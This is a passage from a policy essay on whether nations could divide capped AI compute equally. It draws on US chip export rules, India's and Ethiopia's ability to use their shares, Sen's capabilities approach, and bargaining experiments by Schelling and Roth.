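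Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new system under which countries that needed licences before the framework, including China, need them again. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might divert chips to China. American companies can still ship chips to their own data centres in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment. Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to evade foreign laws, and it is going over the details with American officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

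The same rule restricts renting. A supplier now needs a licence to ship chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. This requirement is meant to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). For these customers, American export law now counts compute by user as well as by location.

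The government also promotes exports through the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages of American AI technology for sale abroad, and approved packages may get priority in licensing, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *DOC American AI Exports Program*.

### Who chooses the formula

Egan (2025) concludes in *Global Compute and National Security* that the ceilings showed other countries that the United States is "willing and able" to control access to compute. The evidence that it is able is incomplete, because the bureau never had to enforce the ceilings. But the bureau did have the legal authority and a counting system, under which it planned to add up the chips in each licence application and publish every country's running total on a web page. A treaty could use much the same system with different ceilings, at least for chips that need an American licence.

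The United States controls the supply and has had little reason to base those numbers on population. In May 2025, the month it dropped the ceilings, the Trump administration announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that would allow the country to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Each year's imports would be ten times the old limit for a full three years, while the UAE's share of the example cap by population would be 28,000 H100-equivalents. A different formula for China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, limited a chip's total shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments to users in the United States. Since China has about four times as many people as the United States, this allowed it at most about one-eighth as many chips per person.

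The Cairo Review argues that such control is coercive, drawing on the philosopher Laura Valentini's view that people who coerce others must be able to justify the terms to those they coerce. India would find a population formula much easier to accept than a ceiling of 34 chips per million people. But the export ceilings are no evidence that the United States would accept such a formula, because they cost it only sales, while the formula would take away most of its own compute.

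A supplier can also change its formula without asking anyone, and the framework lasted only four months. Countries that had planned data centres around a ceiling of 50,000 chips had no right to them afterwards. An entitlement under a treaty would be more secure if the supplier had signed the treaty and agreed to license the chips. The United States might be more willing to sign if its control over supply were weakening. Harithas warned that strict limits could push Tier 2 countries to build alternatives to American technology. At the time, however, Huawei's chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's, and China could not make enough to export many.

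## What India and Ethiopia could do with an equal share

Even if chip suppliers agreed to serve every country, equal shares of compute would bring unequal benefits. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen criticised theories of justice that compare people by the resources they hold, since people differ in what they can do with them. Someone who can't walk gets less from the same income than someone who can, because part of it has to pay for a wheelchair and taxis. Sen concluded that equality should concern capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be, such as moving around or staying well nourished.

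A conversion factor is a condition that determines how much benefit a person or country gets from a resource. For a bicycle, conversion factors include the rider's health, the state of the roads and whether local custom lets women ride.

### What compute needs before it is useful

A country with permission to use compute needs at least six other things.

- Electricity. Chips run day and night, so the supply has to be steady. World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, cites a study in which more than 60 percent of developing countries faced significant energy security problems.
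- Money for chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, cost $30,000 to $40,000 each.
- Skilled people. Engineers learn much of what they need to run a large cluster on the job, and those who have learned it often leave for richer countries.
- Data in local languages. Without it, a model serves most of the population badly.
- Connections. According to eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet and 27 percent in low-income countries.
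- Institutions that investors trust, such as courts that enforce contracts.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* has a similar list of "complements" to AI and finds that developing countries often lack all of them. Lacking even one can make the rest nearly useless, as when Congolese vaccine doses neared expiry while the country was not ready to administer them.

According to the World Bank, high-income countries have 97 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest supercomputers. Low-income countries have 9 percent of the world's people but less than 0.1 percent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space. Neither figure measures AI chips directly, and the World Bank calls its comparison only indicative. Under the example cap, low-income countries would be entitled to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

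### India's subsidised chips

India's share of the example cap would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. An existing government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, shows how quickly Indian users take up compute. The government approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.07 billion over five years. The mission mostly signs up private cloud companies and subsidises approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies that rent from them, rather than buying chips itself.

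By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 chips, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). That is about 1 percent of India's share if every chip counts as an H100, and less in practice because many are slower.

Subsidised chips are cheap to rent in India. Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) gives prices of roughly $0.67 to $0.95 an hour. The higher figure, 92 rupees, matches what The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reported for an H100. It is about 60 percent of the lowest bidder's 153 rupees, which fits press reports that the government pays 40 percent of the bill.

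Even so, users took up only a small part of the pool. According to the website veda.ng, citing a report in *The Economic Times*, companies had committed 33,099 chips, the mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) blames slow installation, slow approval and users' lack of money. The problem persisted into the autumn. In Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), an official says there is "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to let the cloud companies sell computing time abroad until demand at home grows.

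Two weeks later the same newspaper, Business Standard, described a shortage in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Founders complained of waiting three or four months for chips, and an executive at Juspay, a payments company, said the company would spend more on chips if it could get them.

These reports probably conflict less than they seem. The official count includes chips that a company has promised to supply, some of which may not have been installed. The government counted 34,381 chips in July 2025, but the investor Rajan Anandan, quoted in NDTV's *Affordablity Is Key To AI Success In India* (2026), says all of India had fewer than 10,000 active chips at the end of 2025. A pool with an application process also gives little help to companies that want to own their chips or need them immediately.

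Developed countries also leave chips unused. South Korea has plenty of engineers and reliable electricity, yet Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that only 51.8 percent of the country's 10,104 state-allocated chips were in use in September 2026. Part of India's trouble is therefore that public allocation schemes are hard to run anywhere.

Skills and data matter as well. The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, surveyed 308 people involved in AI and found that the main constraints were a shortage of talent and poorly standardised data, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026).

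Skilled teams can do a lot with a small amount of compute. The start-up Sarvam AI reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, about a thousandth of India's share, with the government covering about $10 million of the $25 million bill. Sarvam has since launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a minister told parliament (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026).

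According to the same reply, the government has approved 237 projects for subsidised compute and granted 9.3 million chip-hours, which the whole pool could supply in about ten days. Sarvam's six months alone would come to about 18 million chip-hours, so the total probably excludes the companies that train large models.

Abhishek Singh, an official at India's technology ministry, estimated that the country could need up to 200,000 chips as AI spreads to millions of users (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*). India's equal share is about eighteen times that, so for the next few years it would hardly restrict India, and permission to use more chips would help the country little.

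### The cost of filling Ethiopia's share

Ethiopia has nearly 140 million people, so its share would be about 330,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows estimates of what each country would need to fill its share with its own chips. The estimates are based on round figures of $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by Harithas's conversion of the American chip ceilings, and one megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents. They also use round figures for India's national income (about $4 trillion) and generating capacity (about 500,000 megawatts), and for Ethiopia's (about $120 billion and 9,500 megawatts).

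| | India | Ethiopia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share in H100-equivalents | 3,560,000 | 330,000 |
| Purchase cost | $89 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Cost as a share of one year's national income | 2.2% | 7% |
| Power needed | 3,560 MW | 330 MW |
| Power as a share of generating capacity | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Ethiopia collects less than a tenth of its national income in taxes, so buying the chips would take most of a year's tax revenue. If the chips last five years, replacing them would cost about $1.7 billion a year. Newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power, but servers, cables and buildings cost extra.

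Electricity looks easier, but the chips would still use perhaps 7 to 10 percent of what Ethiopia generates. The country opened a dam on the Blue Nile in 2025 that accounts for more than half of its generating capacity, and Bitcoin miners there already draw several hundred megawatts. But dams rarely run at full capacity, and the chips would need 330 megawatts all the time, or 2.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The government would have to explain why it was giving this much to a data centre when almost half of Ethiopians have no electricity at home.

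Ethiopia would also struggle to use so many chips. At the realistic speed used earlier for the draft treaty, the chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two hours. Ethiopians would probably gain more from adapting an existing model to Amharic or Oromo than from training a new one. The draft treaty allows up to 10^23 FLOP for such further training, which eight H100s could complete in a year. Good text and recordings in those languages are much scarcer than the computing power needed.

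### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Ethiopia has cheap hydropower, so it might hope that foreign companies would build data centres there and pay for the chips. Lokshin examines this possibility in a July 2026 World Bank working paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, using a model of trade in compute that covers 85 countries.

In the model, each country produces compute from hardware, electricity and data centres, up to its capacity. Buyers consider the production cost, an added cost for the delay in sending data over long distances, and a premium for relying on a country whose government they distrust.

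Hardware makes up roughly 90 percent of the cost of producing compute, and chips cost about the same everywhere. Production costs therefore differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Suppose an hour of compute costs $2 to produce, including $1.80 for hardware. Even free electricity and a free building would save only 20 cents. A customer who fears that a government might cut the connection or seize the data could easily want a discount of more than 20 cents.

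Borrowing costs also matter more than electricity prices. Lokshin finds that paying 10 percentage points more for capital adds about $0.29 to each chip-hour, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. For a $25,000 chip running continuously, the extra cost is $2,500 a year, or about 29 cents an hour.

In the model, several developing countries are among the cheapest producers but lose nearly all of their potential exports because buyers in rich countries distrust them. Lokshin concludes that the main constraint is institutional credibility, which includes enforceable data rules, stable regulation, dependable power contracts and good political relations with buyers. Actual investment fits this reasonably well. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer but has only 5 megawatts of data centres, while Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most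 investment among developing countries despite middling costs.

Ethiopia would probably face high financing costs because it defaulted on its international bond in December 2023 and its government cut off the internet in Tigray for much of the 2020–2022 war.

Foreign partners can sometimes make plans for a large data centre credible, even in a small country that isn't especially rich. Armenia, which has about three million people, is getting 50,000 chips as part of a $4 billion investment, according to Lokshin. Its equal share would be about 7,000 H100-equivalents, so the project would put it far over its limit.

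Lokshin's model assumes that compute is sold abroad and that there is no cap. An Ethiopian hospital would not need persuading to trust a data centre in Addis Ababa, though lenders would still charge the centre's owner a high rate. A cap could also change what foreign companies would accept. If the treaty counted chips by location and banned leasing, a company that had run out of permissions at home could use Ethiopia's only by building there. At the hypothetical rent of $3 an hour, an extra 29 cents for capital would not deter it. If the treaty allowed leasing, the company could pay Ethiopia and keep its chips in Texas.

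### Building or adopting

Many development economists would advise Ethiopia not to try to use its full share. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says in the bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. The *World Development Report* distinguishes adopting existing tools, adapting them to local conditions and advancing the technology by building frontier models. It forecasts the largest gains from adapting and describes building frontier models as unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. Much of what it recommends works by text message or voice call on a basic phone.

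*Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026) argues that public debt is already high in much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. It recommends better governance and conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that if AI and robots come to do most valuable work, their owners will get rich, so poor countries should help their firms accumulate as much of this capital as possible. The disagreement with the case for adoption is partly about timing. Adoption is clearly the better use of Ethiopia's money this year, but a country that only ever rents AI could miss most of the income if Proenca's scenario comes true.

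The case for adoption also assumes that somebody else has computing power to rent out. Under a tight cap, an Ethiopian clinic that used an American model would compete with American customers for a limited supply, and prices would rise. A national share would then help guarantee access, even if Ethiopia never built a data centre. It could keep its own chips abroad, as Estonia keeps servers in Luxembourg under an agreement that gives them the same rights as an embassy.

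### Adjusting shares for weak conversion

If equal shares give Ethiopians less benefit than Americans, Sen's argument might call for giving Ethiopia more. *Just Burdens* (Frey 2022), a philosophy thesis, develops this idea for emission rights within a wealthy country. Frey imagines an island running out of wood, where people disagree about whether the existing inequalities are just. Equal amounts of wood would be a good compromise, because people who think the island is already just would see it stay that way, and people who think it unjust would see it become more equal.

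The compromise works only if everyone gets the same benefit from a given amount of wood. This isn't true of emissions, since someone in the countryside may need to emit more than a city dweller to live equally well. Frey therefore proposes starting with equal emission rights and giving extra rights to people who need more through no fault of their own.

Applying this rule to compute could reduce the total benefit. Suppose two countries with equal populations divide 100 units of compute. One gets one unit of benefit from each unit of compute, and the other gets a quarter of a unit.

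| Division of compute | Benefit to strong converter | Benefit to weak converter | Total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 20 and 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Equalising the benefit means giving four fifths of the compute to the country that benefits less from each unit of it. That country gains 7.5 units of benefit and the other loses 30. Someone who cares a great deal about equality might accept this loss.

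But the calculation assumes that a country that is worse at turning compute into benefit will always gain from having more of it. That assumption holds in Frey's case, where a rural household with extra emission rights can drive further or heat its home for longer. Compute is different because a country also needs engineers and electricity to use it. If Ethiopia has enough of both for only five units, it gets five units of benefit whether its share is 50 or 80, since a larger share would not relieve the shortage.

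Responsibility is also harder to judge for countries than for people. A person who lives far from a hospital may have had little choice, but a government chooses whether to maintain its power grid or shut down the internet, and its citizens mostly have no say. Giving extra compute to countries with weak institutions could reward the governments that weakened them, and would give every government a reason to understate its abilities.

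It makes more sense to help with whatever is missing, such as power lines, university places or language data. Caney's isolation objection supports this, because help for people who are worse off need not be compute. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, makes a similar case about India, where compute subsidies take more than 40 percent of the AI budget. Sahdev argues that the price of computing falls without public money, but that nobody else will pay to collect data in India's many languages. A cap would make compute scarcer, so prices would be less certain to fall, but the point about language data would still hold.

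Rich countries might refuse to pay for such help, just as they might refuse to fund aid offered in place of emission permits. A treaty could instead fund it through a small fee on all leased permissions, with the money going to conversion factors in the countries that use the smallest fraction of their shares.

### The value of an unused share

A defender of equal shares can reply that Ethiopia could benefit without running any chips. At the hypothetical rent of $3 an hour, leasing out its whole share would bring in about $8.7 billion a year, slightly more than the chips would cost. Even a tenth of that rent would bring in $870 million a year, which could pay for power lines and engineering schools and so improve Ethiopia's conversion factors. But Sen's point also applies to money, and a government that investors have good reason to distrust may waste the rent.

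Ethiopia could also ask for something other than cash, such as cheap access to models, training for its engineers or a data centre. It would have little leverage on its own, because it would hold less than 2 percent of the permissions and companies could get permissions from other countries. The countries of Africa together would hold almost a fifth.

The reply is also an argument against cutting the share of a country that uses little of it now. Anandan estimates that India's active chips increased tenfold in the eight or nine months after the end of 2025. If a treaty had based India's share on its use at the end of 2025, India would have reached its limit almost immediately.

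## Equal division in bargaining experiments and international talks

Governments that disagree about justice might still settle on equal shares, because an equal split is often the only one that everybody expects everybody else to accept. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960). He asked 40 people how they would divide $100 with a partner they couldn't talk to. Each partner would write down a claim. If the two claims came to $100 or less, both would get what they had claimed, and otherwise neither would get anything. Thirty-six of the 40 claimed $50.

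A split of $60 and $40 would also have paid out if both partners had chosen it, but neither could expect the other to think of it. Schelling called a solution like the $50 claim a focal point, which people settle on because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one.

Schelling thought that focal points also matter when people can talk. In most bargains, both sides prefer a range of outcomes to no deal, and neither has a compelling reason to stop at any particular point in that range. A negotiator who retreats from 60 percent to 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, but one who retreats to 49 will find it hard to explain why 48 is out of the question. He observed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something as crude as equal shares, or shares in proportion to population or national income. For example, the countries that funded a United Nations relief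 agency in the 1940s settled on a flat 1 percent of national income, which was also what the United States wanted.

A government that believes in the common-resource argument and a government that only wants a quick treaty could therefore both agree to equal shares. But the obvious split depends on which facts people are given. In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 in tax between them, again without talking. Twelve of the 16 people who answered thought the richer one should pay $15 and the poorer one $10, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people split the tax in half instead.

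Much of the skill in bargaining is therefore in choosing which figures the negotiators see. If a treaty secretariat circulated population tables, equal shares per person would look natural. A register of chips would draw attention to what each country already has. If the secretariat circulated all the figures at once, the negotiators might fall back on the crudest kind of equality, which in Schelling's problems was an equal share for each bargainer. In a treaty, that would mean an equal share for each state.

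### The lottery-ticket experiments

Between 1979 and 1982, the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues tested what people do when "equal" can mean two different things. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes the first experiment, from 1979. Two players at separate computer terminals divided 100 lottery tickets by exchanging messages and offers. Each ticket gave a player a 1 percent chance of winning their own prize. Players who failed to agree in time won nothing. In one game, the first player's prize was $1.25 and the second's was $3.75.

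With 50 tickets each, the players would have equal chances of winning, but the first would win about 63 cents on average and the second about $1.88. Giving the first player 75 tickets and the second 25 would equalise their average winnings at about 94 cents.

Eight pairs played this game with each player knowing only their own prize. The player with the smaller prize got an average of 2.5 fewer tickets than the other, which is close to an equal split. In eleven other pairs, both players knew both prizes, and the player with the smaller prize got an average of 34.6 more tickets. That is over two thirds of the 50-ticket lead that would have given both players the same expected money.

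This was a problem for the leading theory of bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The theory uses only each player's preferences among the possible outcomes and what each gets if talks fail. Each ticket gives a player a 1 percent chance of winning their own prize, whatever the prize is worth. The theory therefore implies that each player should get 50 tickets, whether or not they know each other's prizes, but the players evidently compared prizes.

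Roth and Malouf then ran a similar experiment with chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 3 cents to the other. When the players knew both values, the average agreement again fell between equal chips and equal money. In three of the four games, however, 20 of the 36 bargains ended at exactly equal money, and scattered other results pulled the average down. Bargaining face to face may strengthen the tendency toward equal money. In a 1975 experiment that Roth and Malouf review, ten pairs sat at a table to divide 60 chips worth twice as much to one player as to the other, and all ten chose equal money.

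To find out whose knowledge mattered, Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, gave one player a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. In some pairs neither player knew the other's prize, in some only one did, and in some both did. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, report that the result depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. When that player did, agreements moved towards equal expected money, which takes 80 tickets for the $5 player and 20 for the other. Otherwise they stayed near 50 each, even when the $20 player knew both prizes. Talks also broke down more often when players weren't sure what their opponents had been told.

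Lottery tickets correspond to compute, and expected winnings correspond to the benefit a country gets from it. The $20 and $5 prizes have the same ratio as the benefits in the earlier two-country example, where equalising the benefit also took an 80–20 split. If the experiments are a guide, Ethiopia would probably accept an equal amount of compute per person as long as it didn't know how much more Americans gain from theirs. Once it knew, it would have grounds to ask for a larger share or for help with electricity and training.

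Other evidence also suggests that shared information moves agreements towards equal benefit. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. According to *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, the average gap between the players' shares was about 10 percentage points when both knew the size of the sum and about 20 when either didn't. AI companies keep much of what they earn from their compute confidential, so governments would bargain with poor information.

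The players in Roth's experiments were mostly students bargaining over a few dollars, and they couldn't sell their tickets. More importantly, both players went home with nothing if they failed to agree, whereas the United States would keep nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute if compute talks failed.

### Rival focal points among nations

Nations can divide compute equally in several obvious ways, whereas two people dividing $100 have only one. The table shows four rules applied to the estimated stock of 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, of which the United States has about 72 percent and China about 10 percent. The first three rules reduce the world's total to the example cap of 20 million. The fourth lets every nation keep the compute it has but forbids adding more.

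| Rule | United States | China | All other countries | World total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal per person | 0.84 million | 3.4 million | 15.8 million | 20 million |
| Equal per country | 0.1 million | 0.1 million | 19.8 million | 20 million |
| Equal percentage cuts | 14.4 million | 2.0 million | 3.6 million | 20 million |
| Present holdings | 31.7 million | 4.4 million | 7.9 million | 44 million |

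Each rule can be stated in one sentence and has some precedent. Countries have equal votes in the UN General Assembly, and the American chip ceilings were equal for most countries. Equal percentage cuts leave every country's share of the total unchanged, so a diplomat who proposes that everyone reduce by 55 percent is defending the current distribution in terms that sound even-handed.

Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, illustrate the difficulty with an example in which $30 is to be divided between two people, one of whom already has $10. An equal division could give each person $15, or it could give $10 to the person who already has money and $20 to the other, so that both end up with $20. The person with $10 will naturally argue for the first split. Similarly, a country with many chips could propose sharing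 only future chips equally, and a country with none could reply that existing chips should count too.

*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a 1992 experiment that bears on whether people divide money equally or by what each side contributes. Pairs of players needed four aces between them to earn £10. The experimenters dealt the aces at random, and the players then claimed parts of the £10 without talking. When each player had two aces, 95 percent claimed £5. Among players with three aces, 52 percent still claimed £5, 24 percent claimed £6, apparently as a compromise, and only 12 percent claimed the £7.50 that matched their cards. Among players with one ace, 48 percent claimed £5 and 33 percent claimed £2.50.

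In this study, people still tended to divide equally when they held unequal numbers of aces. But they hadn't earned the aces, and three were worthless without the fourth, whereas American data centres work well without anyone else's chips.

Focal points also lose much of their power when people want different outcomes. Isoni and colleagues report an experiment in which players earned money if they chose the same option, X or Y, as a partner they couldn't talk to. When both options paid everyone $5, 76 percent chose X, so two players paired at random would match 64 percent of the time. The experimenters then raised one player's payment for X and the other player's payment for Y to $5.10. The chance of matching fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent that tossing coins would give. Since a ten-cent difference had this effect, an obvious formula may do little to help countries agree when it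 would take away 94 percent of one country's compute.

When people can talk, the evidence is mixed. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes a game in which two players had 90 seconds to agree who would take which discs on a board. The discs' positions didn't matter under the rules, but in one layout the player with the more valuable discs nearby earned about 10 percent more on average over 72 matches. In many other matches, both players claimed the most valuable disc until one gave way just before the deadline.

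### Which rules climate negotiators support

Lange and colleagues studied how countries choose among fairness rules in real negotiations. In 2004 they contacted about 1,500 people involved in international climate policy, and 230 took part. The questionnaire described four rules. Two of them, equal emissions per person and equal percentage cuts, correspond to rules for compute. The other two divide the costs of cutting emissions among countries in proportion to how much they emit ("polluter pays") or to their national income ("ability to pay"). Respondents judged how strongly four parties would support each rule: the European Union, Russia, the United States, and the G77 group of developing countries together with China. The table gives the percentage who expected high or very high support.

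| Party | Equal per person | Equal percentage cuts | Polluter pays | Ability to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 40 | 51 | 78 | 56 |
| G77 and China | 60 | 29 | 61 | 66 |
| Russia | 31 | 54 | 43 | 53 |
| United States | 36 | 61 | 41 | 30 |

Lange and colleagues used a model of energy markets to estimate what each rule would cost each party in 2020. Equal emissions per person was the most expensive of the four rules for the European Union, Russia and the United States, and the cheapest for the developing countries. For the European Union and Russia, the cheaper a rule was, the more respondents thought that party supported it. The pattern is weaker for the United States and the developing countries. Ability to pay had the lowest estimated cost for the United States, yet respondents thought Americans supported it least. The estimate assumed rapid growth in developing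 countries, whereas American negotiators may have been thinking about incomes at the time.

Respondents were also less likely to attribute self-interest to their own side. In *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier version of the study by Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 97 percent of European respondents said that self-interest played an important role in the developing countries' choice of rule, compared with 75 percent of respondents from those countries. Asked about the European Union, 71 percent of respondents from developing countries said that self-interest played an important role, compared with 52 percent of Europeans.

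One weakness of the survey is that it recorded what people believed about each party's position. Someone unsure of the American position might have guessed whatever would suit the United States, and such guesses would produce much the same table even if governments chose their rules on principle. Only about 4 percent of the respondents lived in the United States, so the American row almost entirely reflects the views of people living elsewhere. Still, many respondents had watched the negotiations at close range and are unlikely to have been badly wrong about who wanted equal shares per person.

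The climate talks fit the same pattern. Developing countries often invoked that rule, and in 2007 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, backed equal emissions per person as a long-term goal, but no climate treaty adopted it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set percentage targets for richer countries relative to their past emissions, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government choose its own target. The 1992 climate convention used a phrase all the parties could accept, "common but differentiated responsibilities", which implies that richer countries should do more but contains no formula. Posner and Sunstein had likewise judged that permits based on existing emissions were more likely to win over wealthy and powerful nations.

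### A bargain over 72 percent of the world's compute

Suppose the United States has 72 of the world's 100 units of compute and bargains with the rest of the world, which has the other 28. If the talks fail, both sides keep what they have (the disagreement point). A treaty would cap the total at 100 units and divide them. For simplicity, assume a unit is worth the same to both sides.

The United States would gain something from a treaty if it fears uncontrolled AI. Let f be the value it puts on the reduction in that danger, measured in units of compute, and let m be any payment it receives from the others. It will accept a share of s units if:

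s + f + m > 72

With a share of 4 units, roughly its share of world population, the condition becomes f + m > 68.

| Value of reduced danger (f) | Payment (m) | American gain or loss at 4 units | Accepts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | −58 | No |
| 40 | 0 | −28 | No |
| 80 | 0 | +12 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | +2 | Yes |
| 10 | 60 | +2 | Yes |

An American government that saw AI as a moderate risk would therefore refuse, and one that expected catastrophe without a treaty would accept. The payments in the last two rows would be very large. If the 100 units are the example cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, each unit is worth about $5.3 billion a year at the hypothetical rent of $3 an hour, so a payment of 60 units is about $315 billion a year. Such a payment would also defeat much of the purpose of equal division, because the rest of the world would buy most of its equal share from the United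 States at nearly the full price.

Leasing could lower the value of f above which the United States would sign, but only if the lease price were below the units' full value. If American companies could lease back all 68 units at a quarter of their value, the treaty would cost the United States only 17 units, and the country would sign if f were above 17. Developing countries would then get far less from their shares.

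Being willing to accept 4 units rather than no treaty doesn't mean that the United States would end up with 4. Suppose that both sides value the reduction in danger at 80. Each would then accept any division of the 100 units in preference to no treaty, so the United States could hold out for 72 and the others could hold out for 96. Nash's theory selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In this example that means equal gains, and if g is the value that the rest of the world puts on the reduction in danger, the American share is:

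s = 72 + (g − f) / 2

The United States keeps 72 units when both sides are equally afraid. A more frightened party gives up more, but for the United States to fall to 4 units, its share under equal division per person, f would have to exceed g by 136 units, nearly twice the value of all the compute it has.

Roth's experiments show that people don't always follow Nash's theory, so a focal point could help determine the outcome. If both sides would accept anything from 0 to 100, the expectation that everyone will insist on equal shares per person could lead them to settle on 4. But if f is only 10 and there is no payment, the United States won't accept less than 62 units, however obvious an equal share per person may seem to everyone else. A focal point can select an outcome only from those that both sides prefer to no deal. Lange and colleagues similarly wrote of the climate talks that the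 huge transfers implied by strictly equal emissions per person were not a feasible outcome.

Pride can shrink the range further. Isoni and colleagues note that people in ultimatum games often turn down offers below 20 percent of the money, although refusing leaves them with nothing. The United States might reject a treaty that left it only slightly better off while others gained a great deal, and India might reject equal percentage cuts for the same reason.

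The example also assumes that the United States would believe a treaty with equal shares makes AI safer. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies need to stay ahead in computing power because authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which raises the risk of a catastrophic accident. Someone who holds this view would think the danger increased under a treaty that cut the American share from 72 percent to 4 and raised China's from 10 to 17. Then f is negative, and more fear makes the United States less willing to sign.

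### What governments and campaigners asked for in 2026

The best-known proposals at the AI meetings of 2026 were for access to AI, not quotas of compute. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that speakers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July called for more cooperation between rich and poor countries. China was courting developing countries there with offers of training and infrastructure. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, warned against regulating "at the very beginning" and said countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy.

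The United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance the same month. Shortly beforehand, a UN panel had proposed a shared framework for responsible AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). Two coalitions of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) accuses a handful of American and Chinese companies of controlling over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. It lists five demands, including investment in "global public compute" and common but differentiated responsibilities in AI cooperation. The campaigners took this last principle from the climate talks, where governments had accepted it, instead of demanding the equal shares per person that governments had not agreed to.

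In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. That list doesn't include dividing compute. A delegate may have raised quotas in a speech at one of these meetings, but no government is known to have demanded them.

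A country with very few chips has little reason to ask for quotas while it hopes to get more chips, because quotas require a cap. A cap could raise the price of the AI services it rents from abroad before it received anything in return. Public compute and training, by contrast, add to what a poor country has without requiring the United States to switch anything off. Governments might start to ask for quotas if a cap were seriously negotiated, since they would then be competing for shares of a fixed total.

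### Equal shares as just and as agreeable

The claim that equal shares are just, meaning that people have a right to them, is different from the prediction that governments will agree to them. In Schelling's example, a family and a kidnapper arguing over a ransom may well split the difference, though nobody would call the result fair.

Roth's experiments therefore provide very little evidence about whether people have a right to an equal share of compute. That depends on whether anyone has a stronger claim, as chip owners say they do, and on whether compute is the right thing to equalise when countries benefit from it so differently. A refusal by the United States wouldn't settle these questions either. Rich countries' rejection of equal emission rights showed that such rights were hard to negotiate, but it gave philosophers who believed in them no reason to change their minds.

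The prediction must fit the record of actual bargaining, which is discouraging for equal shares per person. Equal splits are common when the parties start as equals and lose everything if they fail to agree. Nations start with very unequal amounts of compute, have several kinds of equal split to choose from, and seem to prefer the ones that suit them. The outlook could improve if Americans came to fear uncontrolled AI much more and a shared cap would relieve that fear, or if the leasing price were low enough to make an equal share cheap for the United States.

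The two defences are harder to separate as motives. Schelling suspected that appeals to fairness often work because a fair result stands out and so gives everyone a point to settle on. Isoni and colleagues list other reasons why players might choose equal amounts of money, such as a dislike of inequality or a social norm of sharing. If the equal split is also the obvious one, an experiment can't show which of these motives led players to choose it.

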